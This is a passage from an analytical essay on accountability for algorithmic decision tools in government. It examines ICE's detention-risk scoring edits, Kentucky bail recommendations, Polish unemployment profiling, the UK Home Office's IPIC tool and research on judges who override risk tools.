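Suppose Mr Holm, in the benefits office, has an hour, a doctor's letter and a supervisor who approves overrides. Headquarters has bought a tool designed for an insurance company, with the supplier's settings. The tool predicts whether a claimant will return to work within a year, but the legal test is whether the claimant is able to work, and someone who can't work today might be fully recovered in ten months. Mr Holm has control and nobody has concealed anything, but nobody has decided that the prediction is a fair substitute for the legal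 test.

Walton thinks the gap closes only if somebody, perhaps far from Mr Holm's desk, considers the tool's definition and adopts it for this purpose. Buying the tool isn't enough, and neither is being willing to defend its definition if asked. Walton's paper is a preprint that argues from invented examples. Its standard seems right for a tool that may have misread a statute, but excessive for another of his examples, in which software ranks customer-support requests by how likely they are to escalate. Nobody disputes the definition of escalation, and it is hard to see who would have a complaint if the operator simply accepted the ranking, yet Walton still finds a failure there.

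### Many hands and accountability sinks

Responsibility can also be hard to find because so many people contributed. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. At headquarters, a lawyer might have interpreted "substantially limits", a buyer chosen the supplier, an analyst adjusted the points and a manager approved the form. Each contribution would be small and defensible. Matthias's gap requires a machine that behaves unpredictably, but this problem can arise with a spreadsheet if enough people worked on it.

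Walton doubts that responsibility disappears among the contributors. He thinks it "runs downhill" to the front-line official, who is the easiest to replace. That is plausible, but his hiring example is invented, so it can't show where blame goes in real organisations.

Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for a structure that absorbs the consequences of a decision so that nobody has to answer for it. Working Library's *The Unaccountability Machine*, a note on his book, gives the example of a hotel company whose executive cuts the cleaning staff. A guest arrives and finds their room isn't ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but can't produce a room or pass the complaint up to the executive, who never learns what the cut did. Nobody has to punish the clerk, which distinguishes a sink from a crumple zone. Ms Vega would be in the guest's position if she called a helpline whose staff could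 neither change the form nor report what was missing from it.

### Deliberate relocation and drift

Headquarters may have taken control from its caseworkers on purpose, or control may have shifted without anyone planning it. In *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, Davies thinks managers create some accountability sinks to protect themselves, while other sinks are a by-product of making decisions on an industrial scale.

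Drift can happen even if everyone does careful work. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes a chain in which an analyst writes an assessment, an AI system summarises it, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. If a reservation is lost along the way, the executive commits the organisation without knowing the reservation existed. Hill calls this loss "qualification attrition". In the benefits office, the supplier's manual might warn that scores are unreliable for people with very short spells of work. If the training slides shorten the warning and the screen omits it, Mr Holm never sees it. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens.

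Pressure to deliver can have a similar effect. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw on studies of industrial disasters to argue that incentives weaken accountability by shifting effort from checking risks to improving a product's functions. They also cite a US healthcare tool that used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs than others with equivalent conditions, so the tool underestimated their needs. Its developers were concerned about bias but failed to see that this measure would cause it. A setting that harms one group therefore does not prove that anyone intended the harm.

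Records made before the change would be better evidence than the override rate, which could fall whether control was moved deliberately or by drift. If staff at headquarters estimated how many claims each threshold would refuse, and chose 60 with a savings target in mind, they moved control deliberately. If the file contains only an invoice and the supplier's standard settings, drift is more likely. Investigators could also compare how much work it takes to reverse a grant and a refusal. A growing caseload makes both harder to reverse, but somebody had to design a rule that requires a countersignature only for reversing refusals.

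What headquarters did after learning of the problem also matters. If it knew about the trial weeks and left the form alone, it chose to let the drift continue. In a real case, Houston's school district used a proprietary tool to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and in the first three years it pushed out 20% to 25% of those rated ineffective. The district told teachers that it would not reanalyse an individual teacher's score, because that meant rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would be expensive and might change other teachers' results.

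Rubel and colleagues consider this a case of laundering. The notice shows that the district knowingly let errors stand, but not that it adopted the tool to avoid answering for dismissals, since saving money would explain the notice equally well. The district's motive affects how much blame it deserves, but under strict answerability it would owe the teachers an account either way.

### The case for central control

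These arguments don't show that control should have stayed with the caseworkers, who can misuse it. The Boston housing staff used theirs to tip off favoured applicants and choose which missing files to find. Coglianese (2023) argues in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State* that responsible automation could serve the traditional aims of US administrative law, which include keeping officials accountable to elected government and basing decisions on expertise.

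When an agency relies on thousands of officials, some will neglect its policy or pursue their own interests, whereas software carries out the objective its designers gave it. Coglianese adds that an algorithm needs a goal stated in precise mathematical terms, which might create pressure for statutes to define the goals of public programmes more clearly.

Central settings can also be easier to inspect and correct. If five hundred caseworkers each have their own idea of what counts as a failed attempt to work, an outsider would have to study thousands of files to learn the agency's policy in practice, whereas studying a points table might take an afternoon. Once somebody finds the missing field, headquarters can add it to the form for every future claimant, and a minister who answers to the legislature can order the change.

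Not all of this follows as easily as Coglianese suggests. Headquarters got its precise goal by buying a tool while the statute stayed vague, so the demand for precision may give more power to the supplier than to the legislature. Centralisation also increases the harm misconduct can do, because somebody who corrupts the configuration can affect every claim rather than just one caseworker's files.

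Coglianese also compares algorithms with thermometers. An official who penalises a food company for storing food at too high a temperature has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but does not have to explain how it works. The comparison suits predictions better than thresholds, because testing the accuracy of Ms Vega's score would not show whether 60 was the right threshold.

Coglianese himself says that automated tools will carry out the law more accountably than officials as long as their designers answer to the public and their objectives fit the legislation and serve no private interest. In practice, this means the settings must be public and somebody with the power to change them must answer for them. If headquarters publishes the threshold but nobody has to defend it, Ms Vega can see why she lost but can argue only with Mr Holm. Legislators can question a director who answers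 for the programme, but not about a secret threshold that they don't know exists.

Baum and colleagues offer a reason for holding the director responsible rather than Mr Holm. They argue that someone who sets the terms in advance is exercising control, and so must answer for them even if no one has first proved that she was at fault. They developed this account for AI agents, using the example of a research leader whose software handles her correspondence, so applying it to a benefits agency extends it. They also discuss the risk that setting terms in advance gives only an illusion of control. A director who approves fifty pages of settings she doesn't understand would be in much the same position as Mr Holm with his forty files.

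## Natural experiments: what happened when a tool's recommendations changed

The arguments about blame depend on the assumption that headquarters can change what its officials decide by changing the settings. Mr Holm's office is invented, so we can't use it to test this assumption. We can test it by comparing decisions made before and after somebody changed a real tool, provided the law and the officials stayed the same. Researchers call such a change a natural experiment because nobody arranged it for research.

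Two US cases come close to natural experiments. In 2017 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports immigrants, stopped its software from recommending release. In 2011 Kentucky's bail judges began receiving recommendations along with the risk scores they already had.

### How the ICE tool scored a person

ICE holds people while the government decides whether to deport them. The law requires detention for some, such as those with certain convictions. ICE may detain the others, release them, or release them on bond, a deposit of at least $1,500. In 2012 it began using a program called the Risk Classification Assessment for these decisions, and by the end of January 2013 the program was in use nationwide, for 350,000 to 450,000 people a year. Koulish and Evans (2022), in *Punishing with Impunity*, write that the government meant the program to curb detention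 by limiting it to people who were dangerous or likely to flee.

The scoring rules became public only through a lawsuit. Evans and Koulish (2020) recount in *Manipulating Risk* that they asked for the rules in 2014, and the Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, replied that it had no such records. They sued with several colleagues, settled the day before Donald Trump first took office in January 2017, and eventually received more than 1,700 pages of rules, training materials and memos. They also asked for the evidence behind the points but received nothing that explained where the points came from.

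The program adds up one score for danger to the public and another for risk of flight. It converts each score into low, medium or high, then looks up the pair in a grid to find the recommendation. The officer who entered the data states whether he agrees, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The supervisor can accept the recommendation without looking at the factors behind it, but has to write a justification for departing from it.

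Suppose that in 2013 the police arrest a man, Mr Sosa, for driving without a licence and hand him to ICE. He has one conviction for the same offence, from two years earlier. Each offence adds 2 points to his danger score, for a total of 4, the highest score that still counts as low. Ties to the community subtract points from his flight score. He gets −1 for living with his family, −1 for having been at the same address for over six months, −2 for his American wife, −1 for a valid identity document and −1 for having a lawyer. His total is −6, and a score of −5 or lower counts as low. Because both scores are low, the tool recommends releasing him.

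If the police had arrested him for drink-driving, the charge would have added 7 points, even without a conviction. His danger level would then have been medium, and the program would have left the decision to the supervisor.

### Three versions of the same grid

ICE could edit the points, the thresholds and the grid. Evans and Koulish found 19 versions, which they group into three periods. The grid below applies to people whom the law didn't require ICE to detain and who had no "special vulnerability", such as pregnancy or a serious illness.

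| Danger | Flight risk | From 2012 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Low | High | Detain, with bond | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, no bond |
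| Medium | High | Detain, with bond | Detain, with bond | Detain, no bond |
| High | Low | Detain, with bond | Detain, with bond | Detain, no bond |
| High | Medium | Detain, with bond | Detain, no bond | Detain, no bond |
| High | High | Detain, with bond | Detain, no bond | Detain, no bond |

At first none of the nine combinations led to detention without bond, but by 2015 five did. People in those groups could still ask an immigration judge for a bond, but they often had to wait weeks for a hearing, and the judge never saw the program's output.

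ICE headquarters explained the January 2014 edits in a memo to its field offices. It wanted the scoring to fit its enforcement priorities and the "actual Detain/Release decisions currently being generated" by the program's users, and it expected the edits to reduce overrides. Some edits made the program stricter by lowering the maximum score for low danger from 4 points to 3 and for medium danger from 11 to 8, and by counting drug possession as a moderate offence. Others made it more lenient by giving less weight to petty larceny and more to a settled home, so that people with community ties and no criminal record would more often get a recommendation to release.

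The February 2015 version followed President Obama's new deportation priorities. ICE dropped most of the flight-risk factors, including whether the person had absconded before, and gave 14 points to anyone who had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014. The tool also stopped recommending bond for anyone.

Mr Sosa's risk of fleeing or hurting someone was the same under every version of the tool, but his result would have been different each time. In 2014 his 4 points made him a medium danger, so the supervisor decided. In 2015 ICE cut the points for traffic offences like his to zero, which put him back to "release". But if he had crossed the border after 1 January 2014, the 14 points would have outweighed his family ties and sent his case to the supervisor. From June 2017 the tool could not have recommended release, whatever his score.

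Evans and Koulish conclude that the program stopped measuring risk and began to carry out political preferences under the name of risk. They were plaintiffs in the lawsuit and are strong critics of immigration detention, but the program's scoring rules are good evidence for their conclusion. For example, the program gave a drink-driving charge 7 points, as many as intentional homicide. When it set a security level for someone already detained, it removed those 7 points and scored drink-driving by its ordinary severity, which was initially low. If the designers had believed that drink-drivers were as dangerous as killers, they would have used the same score for both purposes.

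An elected government may tell its officials to detain drink-drivers or recent arrivals, and one of the main attractions of central control is that it helps them carry out such instructions consistently. But a supervisor who saw the label "high flight risk" on the screen could reasonably have taken it for a finding about the person, when it might only have meant that the person had entered the country in February 2014.

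Some settings also contradicted the statute. Evans and Koulish found that the program treated removal for violating a protection order as grounds for mandatory detention, although Congress had not included it among those grounds. They think the error may have affected thousands of people, but they don't have a count.

### Why overrides fell from 22% to 8%

*U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, reproduces ICE's figures for 228,095 decisions between July 2012 and December 2013. Officials overrode the program in 49,861 of them, or 21.9%. From January to August 2014, after the new scoring took effect, the rate was 7.6%. The often-repeated fall therefore appears in an official report, but the report gives no underlying counts for 2014, and ICE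 itself supplied the explanation that the scoring edits caused the fall.

The share of cases that the program left to supervisors without a recommendation also fell, from 18.4% to 15.7%, so a lack of recommendations to override doesn't explain the lower override rate. Among cases with a recommendation, the rate fell from about 27% to about 9%.

The counts for the first period show what officials did with each kind of recommendation:

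| Recommendation, July 2012 to December 2013 | Cases | Detained, no bond | Detained, with bond | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain, no bond | 119,674 | 98.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Detain, with bond | 64,892 | 66.2% | 27.6% | 6.2% |
| Release | 1,558 | 16.2% | 17.1% | 66.7% |
| None (supervisor decides) | 41,971 | 41.9% | 28.6% | 29.5% |

These officials often overrode the tool, rejecting nearly three-quarters of its recommendations to offer a bond and a third of its recommendations to release. About 87% of all their overrides in these 17 months made the outcome harsher, which is a reason to doubt that human review will soften a harsh system.

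Many of the overrides corrected the program's mistakes. According to Evans and Koulish, the most common cause in early 2013 was expedited removal, a fast procedure without a court hearing, in which the law requires detention. The program kept recommending a bond, and supervisors kept changing it. In August 2013 ICE made "detain" automatic in these cases, so supervisors no longer had anything to override. DHS OIG reports that ICE also let field offices skip the approval steps.

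The next most common cause was drink-driving. Some field offices detained everyone with a drink-driving arrest, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. ICE told its offices that the program didn't replace local bond policy, and planned to change the scores where necessary.

So supervisors had a lot of control over the settings in this period, and Aghion and Tirole's warning about low override rates applies. Headquarters had adjusted the software to match supervisors' decisions, but a reader who saw only the 7.6% might have concluded that supervisors had started following the software's recommendations against their own judgment.

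Individual supervisors may still have lost some control. Once headquarters changed the scores to match what most supervisors did, a supervisor who was more lenient than most had to justify in writing what the program used to recommend.

Neither rate measures how good the decisions were. The inspectors noted that ICE didn't track how many of the people the program recommended for release later absconded. They also thought its performance measures mainly checked whether the recommendations matched what officers would have done anyway. ICE replied that the program was meant to make decisions consistent and bring them into line with its policies, and that some overrides were desirable.

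### The day "release" disappeared

On 5 June 2017 the program's settings changed, without regard to what officials were already doing. Until then, the program could recommend detention, recommend release or refer the case to a supervisor. Afterwards it could no longer recommend release.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, uses the suddenness of this change to estimate its effect, a design usually called a regression discontinuity in time. People whom ICE arrested in the last week of May should closely resemble those it arrested in the second week of June. The statute was the same, and so were most of the officers. The Trump administration had been taking a harder line on immigration for months, but that would appear in the data as a gradual trend, whereas an edit to the software should produce a sudden jump on one day.

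Hausman finds that releases fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. If ICE made 350,000 such decisions a year, that drop would mean about 17,500 more people in detention, although the law had not changed and the same supervisors were signing.

Officers' override behaviour appeared to change little, as they followed recommendations to detain at only a slightly lower rate after the change than before. In the invented detention agency, where officials judged each case for themselves, agreement with the tool fell sharply when the settings changed. At ICE, releases fell by half instead.

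Supervisors changed their behavior more than officers did. They became more likely to overrule an officer who departed from the program's recommendation and ordered a release. Perhaps they trusted the program and saw less reason for a release it hadn't recommended. They may also have taken the edit to the program as a sign of what headquarters wanted. Either way, releasing someone had become harder. A supervisor could once release a low-risk person by accepting the program's recommendation, but now he had to write a justification or decide a referred case without a recommendation.

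An online extract from Hausman's article, *Risk Assessment as Policy*, concludes that "the software change accomplished a policy change." This describes the result fairly but doesn't identify which part of the software was responsible. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, points out that ICE's risk predictions changed at the same time as its recommendations. If the new scores moved some people into a higher risk band, the tool might have recommended detaining them even under the old menu of options. A written order to release fewer people, if ICE had issued one the same day, would also have caused a sudden drop in releases.

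Headquarters set both the scores and the options, so this matters little in judging whether headquarters had practical control over releases. But it matters a great deal in judging whether a recommendation can change an official's decision without giving him new information.

Other evidence on the 2017 change supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Evans and Koulish cite a Reuters report that the detention rate of people without a criminal record tripled after the change. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) published a declaration that describes a substantial rise in detention at ICE's New York office beginning in 2017. Neither source separates the software's effect from the effects of everything else the new administration did.

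The 2017 edit probably had a larger effect because of the one made in 2015 by an administration with different aims. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* observes that the Obama administration had already removed the recommendation to offer a bond, so removing "release" left detention without bond as the only substantive recommendation.

Years later, officials still seldom departed from the program's recommendations. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people the program recommended detaining, or about 3%. Inspectors sampled 266 of those releases and found that 190 lacked sufficient justification. If ICE responds by requiring fuller reasons for each release, officials will have to do more work to disagree with the program but no more to agree with it.

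### Kentucky: a recommendation without a new prediction

The Kentucky case comes much closer to isolating the effect of the recommendation. After an arrest, a judge decides on what terms the defendant may leave jail until the trial. The judge may set money bail, which requires the defendant to put up money to get out. Kentucky's judges could see whether each defendant was predicted to be at low, moderate or high risk of missing a court date or being rearrested. Before June 2011, the state attached no advice to these levels. A new policy then recommended that judges not set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating the risk stayed the same.

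Albright measures the effect of the recommendation in two ways. One is a difference-in-differences design, which compares how decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants with how they changed for high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation. If judges had become more lenient with everyone in 2011, decisions for high-risk defendants would have changed too, and subtracting that change removes the general shift from the estimate.

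Her other design, differences-in-discontinuities, looks only at cases close to the line between moderate and high risk. Two defendants whose scores fall just on either side of the line are nearly identical, but only one gets the lenient recommendation. Judges might treat them differently anyway, because one carries the label "high". Albright therefore measures the gap in treatment at the line before June 2011, when there was a label but no recommendation, and subtracts it from the gap afterwards.

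The following numbers are invented, but they give effects about as large as the ones she found:

| Defendants | Without money bail, before | Without money bail, after |
|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 40% | 62% |
| All high risk | 20% | 22% |
| Just under the high-risk line | 35% | 50% |
| Just over the high-risk line | 30% | 31% |

In the first two rows, lenient decisions rise by 22 points in one group and 2 in the other. The effect is the 20-point difference, a 50% increase over the original 40%. In the last two rows, the gap at the line grows from 5 points to 19. The extra 14 points are 40% of the original 35%.

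Albright estimates that lenient decisions rose by 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants as a whole, and by around 40% for the marginal cases. She finds no sign that the groups were already diverging before the policy, a trend that would have undermined the comparison.

The policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which seriously complicates the estimates because some judges might have ignored it before. For any who had, the policy supplied a prediction as well as a recommendation, just as at ICE.

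To estimate how many cases this affected, she uses the line between low and moderate risk. The risk level changes there but the recommendation doesn't, so a jump in decisions at that line must come from judges using the risk level. By comparing the jumps before and after June 2011, she estimates that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After she accounts for the remaining cases, the recommendation by itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

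She also looks at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors: no missed court dates, pending cases or convictions. Any judge could tell without a score that they were low risk. Lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points for this group, which is hard to explain if the policy only got judges to read the prediction.

Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), an older study that Albright cites, reached a similar result without modern software. It looked at cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence that official guidelines recommended. Judges gave longer sentences when the recommendation was too high and shorter ones when it was too low. The errors contained no information about the offender, so the recommendation itself must have affected the sentence.

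### Better prediction or less blame

Albright gives two theories of why a recommendation might change a judge's decision. The conventional one is that it improves the judge's prediction of who will cause trouble. In that case the Kentucky policy should have had no effect, because the judges already had the predictions. Her alternative is that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability. People blame a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but if the judge was following an official recommendation, some of the blame goes to whoever designed it.

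A simplified version of the idea shows how this can change decisions. Suppose a judge sets money bail when

qM > D

Here q is the chance that the defendant will cause trouble if the judge is lenient, M is the harm to the judge from such a mistake, and D is the harm, as the judge sees it, of keeping someone in jail who would have caused no trouble. If M is 5 and D is 1, the judge sets money bail for anyone whose risk is above 20%. If some of the blame falls on the recommendation and M drops to 4, the cut-off rises to 25%. A defendant with a 22% risk then goes home without paying, although the judge's estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

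M works like L, the blame for wrongly overruling a tool, which raised the bar for Mr Holm to overrule it. In his office the fear of blame discourages leniency towards claimants, whereas in Kentucky a recommendation made leniency safer. The mechanism is the same in both cases, and whoever chooses the recommendation decides whether it encourages or discourages leniency.

Albright's results count heavily against the prediction theory, at least as a complete explanation. They are weaker evidence for the liability theory, and she claims only that they are consistent with it. Judges might also have followed the recommendation because they took it as the state's view of what was right, or because it saved them from thinking about each case. McLaughlin and Spiess, whose theoretical work she cites, argue that a recommendation may change what decision-makers prefer rather than what they believe.

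One could test these explanations against each other if some judges are more exposed to blame than others. Under the liability theory, the most exposed judges should change their decisions the most, whereas if the recommendation only saved effort, the busiest judges should.

The Kentucky result is more surprising than the ICE result in one respect, because bail judges are independent, whereas ICE officers answer to supervisors who can overrule them. Yet many judges changed their decisions when the recommendation arrived. Researchers have also studied judges who frequently overrule or ignore such tools, and an average increase of 30–40% is compatible with some judges following every recommendation and others following none.

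### The reasoning that eCAT blocked

The ICE and Kentucky tools recommended decisions that officials could reject. The eCAT update that Talbert describes at the US Social Security Administration controlled disability examiners differently, by removing one way of reaching a decision rather than making a recommendation they could reject.

This is good documentary evidence of a constraint, but not of an effect on outcomes, because an examiner who could no longer use the blocked rule might have reached the same decision through another.

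The agency could find out by comparing approvals shortly before and shortly after the update, as Hausman did, because it knows the update's date and keeps a record of each claim. Claims to which the rule could never have applied would serve as a comparison group, like the high-risk defendants in Kentucky. The override rate would be useless here, because an examiner can't override an option that isn't on the screen.

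### What the comparison can settle

| | ICE, 2017 | Kentucky, 2011 | eCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | "Release" removed, and risk scores changed | Recommendation added to existing risk levels | One line of reasoning blocked |
| Who decides | Officers and their supervisors | Independent judges | Disability examiners |
| Measured effect | Releases fell from about 10% to about 5% | Lenient decisions rose by 30–40% in marginal cases | None |
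| Main uncertainty | How much came from the option and how much from the scores | Why the judges followed the recommendation | Whether any outcome changed |

The ICE and Kentucky estimates measure different quantities, even though the numbers are similar. Hausman's covers all decisions, most of which would have ended in detention under either version of the program. Albright's 30–40% covers only defendants near the threshold, where a judge could easily have gone either way and a recommendation is most likely to change the decision. An agency that moved a threshold far from the cases its officials find difficult might see a smaller effect.

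The two studies are strong evidence that the body that configures a tool can change many decisions without changing who signs them. They also show that this doesn't happen only with harsh policies or only with obedient staff. But they don't establish that the officials stopped thinking, because an agency's headquarters can get the same numbers whether its officials agree with it, fear it or don't read the file. A judge who had wanted to be more lenient all along, and who understood that the recommendation gave her some protection, exercised her judgement when she followed it.

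Neither estimate shows whether the new decisions were better or worse. Whether halving releases at ICE was defensible depends on whether the people kept in detention would otherwise have fled or turned up in court. The earlier inspection found that ICE didn't collect the data needed to determine this.

It is also unclear how typical these cases are. To study a change, researchers need to know when it happened and what it altered, and they need records of individual decisions from before and after it. At ICE, getting the edit history took a lawsuit. It is up to lawmakers whether agencies should have to announce such edits as formal rules. But if agencies don't announce them, outsiders will mostly learn about changes that somebody leaked or fought over in court, and those may well have the largest effects.

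## Records and interviews: what human reviewers do

The ICE and Kentucky studies can't show whether the people who signed had read the file. To find out, researchers have examined agencies' records of how often officials depart from a tool's recommendations, and have interviewed the officials. The records are easy to misread, even though they look more objective than the interviews.

### What an override rate counts

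An override rate is the share of recommendations that officials reject. Suppose three benefits offices each receive 1,000 recommendations and reject 20, an override rate of 2%.

| Office | Wrong recommendations | What the officials do | Wrong decisions that go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | Find all 20 and override them | 0 |
| East | 100 | Override 20 on a hunch | 116 |
| West | 100 | Recognise 80, override the worst 20 | 80 |

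North has a low override rate because its tool is good. East's officials sign almost everything without looking and override 20 recommendations on a hunch. One in ten of the recommendations there is wrong, so these overrides correct about 2 errors and reverse about 18 sound decisions. West's officials know their tool is poor, but they think only 20 of its errors are bad enough to justify the paperwork.

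To tell these offices apart, an investigator needs to know which recommendations were wrong and what the officials privately thought of them, and an override log doesn't show either. Rechecking a random sample of files would find some of the errors, but slowly if errors are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes the same problem in testing automated graders. If 20 items in 1,000 are defective, a random sample of 100 contains about two of them, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. North would have to recheck most of its files, or plant some errors, before it could claim that its staff catch errors reliably.

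An override rate can also be low because headquarters has already adjusted the tool to suit its officials, as happened at ICE. The rate doesn't count officials who get the result they want by changing the tool's inputs.

### Poland: 0.58% of profiles changed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to decide what help each unemployed person could get, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020). According to their article *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the questionnaire had 24 questions. The software filled in eight of them, including age, sex and time out of work, from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 after an interview. Each answer carried points, which put the person into one of three profiles.

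People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help. Those in profile III were excluded from nearly all of it and had no right of appeal. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, 33% of the unemployed were in profile III.

Counsellors could change the profile that the software proposed, but they changed only 0.58% of profiles, according to labour ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite. According to the same ministry report, 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. Each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people in 2014. If each of them was profiled once, counsellors made an average of between one and two changes each, so hardly any can have changed profiles regularly.

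Counsellors who changed a profile had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it registered all such changes, which the ministry could inspect. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska name this requirement as one reason counsellors were reluctant to change profiles, because it took time and invited scrutiny.

Counsellors had little time for each interview. Staff at one understaffed job centre, which saw 60 to 70 people a day, estimated that an interview took seven minutes. National records show an average of 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and in 2015 about 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. An interview that short leaves at most 15 seconds for each of the counsellor's 16 questions, which suggests that counsellors skipped some of them. Fifteen seconds is very little time to find out why someone can't get a job, but speed alone doesn't prove that a review is nominal,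 since some cases are easy. Journalists investigating health insurers have used similar timings.

Poland looks like a mixture of East and West. It could also have been a little like North, because nobody has shown how many of the profiles were wrong, and it's hard to say what a "right" profile would have been.

The counsellors had more influence than 0.58% suggests, because they decided what to enter. The ministry advised them to hide the list of answers from the person they were interviewing. Counsellors asked an open question, listened, and ticked whatever seemed closest. One question, about what made it hard to take up work, had 22 possible answers, and homelessness wasn't among them. For homeless people, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the problem was only the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Some asked further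 questions until they found a problem that was on the list. Others made sure that homeless people ended up in profile III whatever their score.

Conditional answers caused similar trouble. Someone might be willing to commute three hours a day for a good wage but not for a bad one, and the counsellor had to decide on the spot whether that counted as "ready".

The ministry decided how much each answer counted and what each profile gave or denied access to, while the counsellor chose which answers to enter. The unemployed person controlled very little, and some of those the researchers interviewed didn't know which profile they had, or that there were profiles. Much of the subjectivity had moved to where the software couldn't record it, although the ministry had promoted the tool as a way to replace subjective judgements with an objective one.

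### The Home Office's accept and reject buttons

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends which action an official should consider next. The official accepts or rejects the recommendation.

Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, obtained internal documents after a year of freedom of information requests and describes them in *Automating the hostile environment*. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International concludes that the design pushes officials towards accepting, and asks what would stop them from rubber-stamping when they have targets and a backlog.

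The Home Office described its review process during a dispute over what else it had to release. According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator, the department said it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject one when the action isn't appropriate. It added that accepting a recommendation has no effect until an official enters the action in the main casework system. The regulator accepted this account, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents and did not need to test how officials behave.

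The two accounts are compatible on most points. An office can have no target for acceptances and still have one for cases completed, and a manager who encourages rejections may not give anyone time to write them up. The extra step after an acceptance weakens Privacy International's argument somewhat, because accepting also takes work. How much depends on whether accepting or rejecting takes longer, and on whether the official who enters the action looks at the case again or just copies it across.

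The Home Office and Privacy International disagree more sharply about what the tool is for. The Home Office says that IPIC only suggests which case to work on, never whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International found references in the training materials to recommendations about bail conditions, deportations, and the scheme under which EU citizens stay in Britain. Even by the Home Office's account, the rules influence whom the department pursues first.

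This evidence concerns the extra work involved in disagreeing, whereas the Polish figures show how often people disagree. The Home Office could test whether having to write a reason deters officials from rejecting recommendations by requiring a reason for acceptances too in half its offices and comparing the rejection rates. The annual check that the Home Office describes wouldn't answer this question, because it samples the data and the rules, not the officials' reviews. In August 2025, Privacy International submitted its objections to the regulator in a *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, which also covers a second tool, for reviewing electronic monitoring.

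### Judges who often overrule

Bail judges in one large mid-Atlantic city in the United States often overrule their tool, both when it recommends release and when it recommends detention, so they plainly have practical control. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether they use that control well.

The researchers evaluate judges against the legal standard. Judges there should release most defendants while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low, and they may not pursue other aims. But a judge who releases more people will see more misconduct even if she judges each person perfectly well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80 of 100 defendants, they estimate how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the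 80 with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those 80 were in jail, so nobody could observe what they would have done outside. The researchers estimate this from the records of other judges, since the court assigns cases more or less at random. In an example with invented numbers, a judge releases 80% of the defendants whose scores are among the lowest 80%, and 13% of those she releases commit misconduct. A more lenient colleague releases 90% of the same group, and the rate is 14%. If the trend continues, the rate for a judge who released the whole group would be 15%, which is the estimate for the tool. A judge who releases the same overall share of defendants as the tool but has a misconduct rate of 17.4% is doing 2.4 percentage points worse.

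In the real data, the average gap is 2.4 points, a 15% rise in misconduct. Angelova and colleagues find that 90% of the judges do worse than the tool when they overrule it, while the other 10% do better. Nearly 70% of the judges would do better by flipping a coin to choose which recommendations to overrule.

The good and bad judges override at similar rates, at similar risk levels and for defendants who look similar on paper. A court administrator who saw only the override figures couldn't tell them apart, and a policy requiring all the judges to override more, or less, would apply equally to the best and the worst.

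The better judges seem to differ from the rest in how they use information that the tool doesn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants. The better judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but otherwise the two groups had similar backgrounds and experience.

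The estimate depends on extending a trend to a judge who releases everyone below the line, and no such judge exists. Several other ways of extending the trend gave similar results. But the evidence comes from one city, the working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it evaluates decisions only by misconduct. The method could not be used in Poland, where nobody had defined a correct result.

Results from other professions are mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who often overrode a test made worse hires. They also cite one in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more.

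The tool's recommendations affect even judges who often overrule it. Release rates fall sharply at the score where the tool switches from "release" to "detain", so whoever sets that threshold can change some of these judges' decisions.

Dasha Pruss interviewed judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) and found that the judges largely ignored a tool meant to inform sentencing by predicting reoffending. She attributes this mainly to organisational factors, including local customs and the way the information reached the judges, and less to personal distrust of algorithms.

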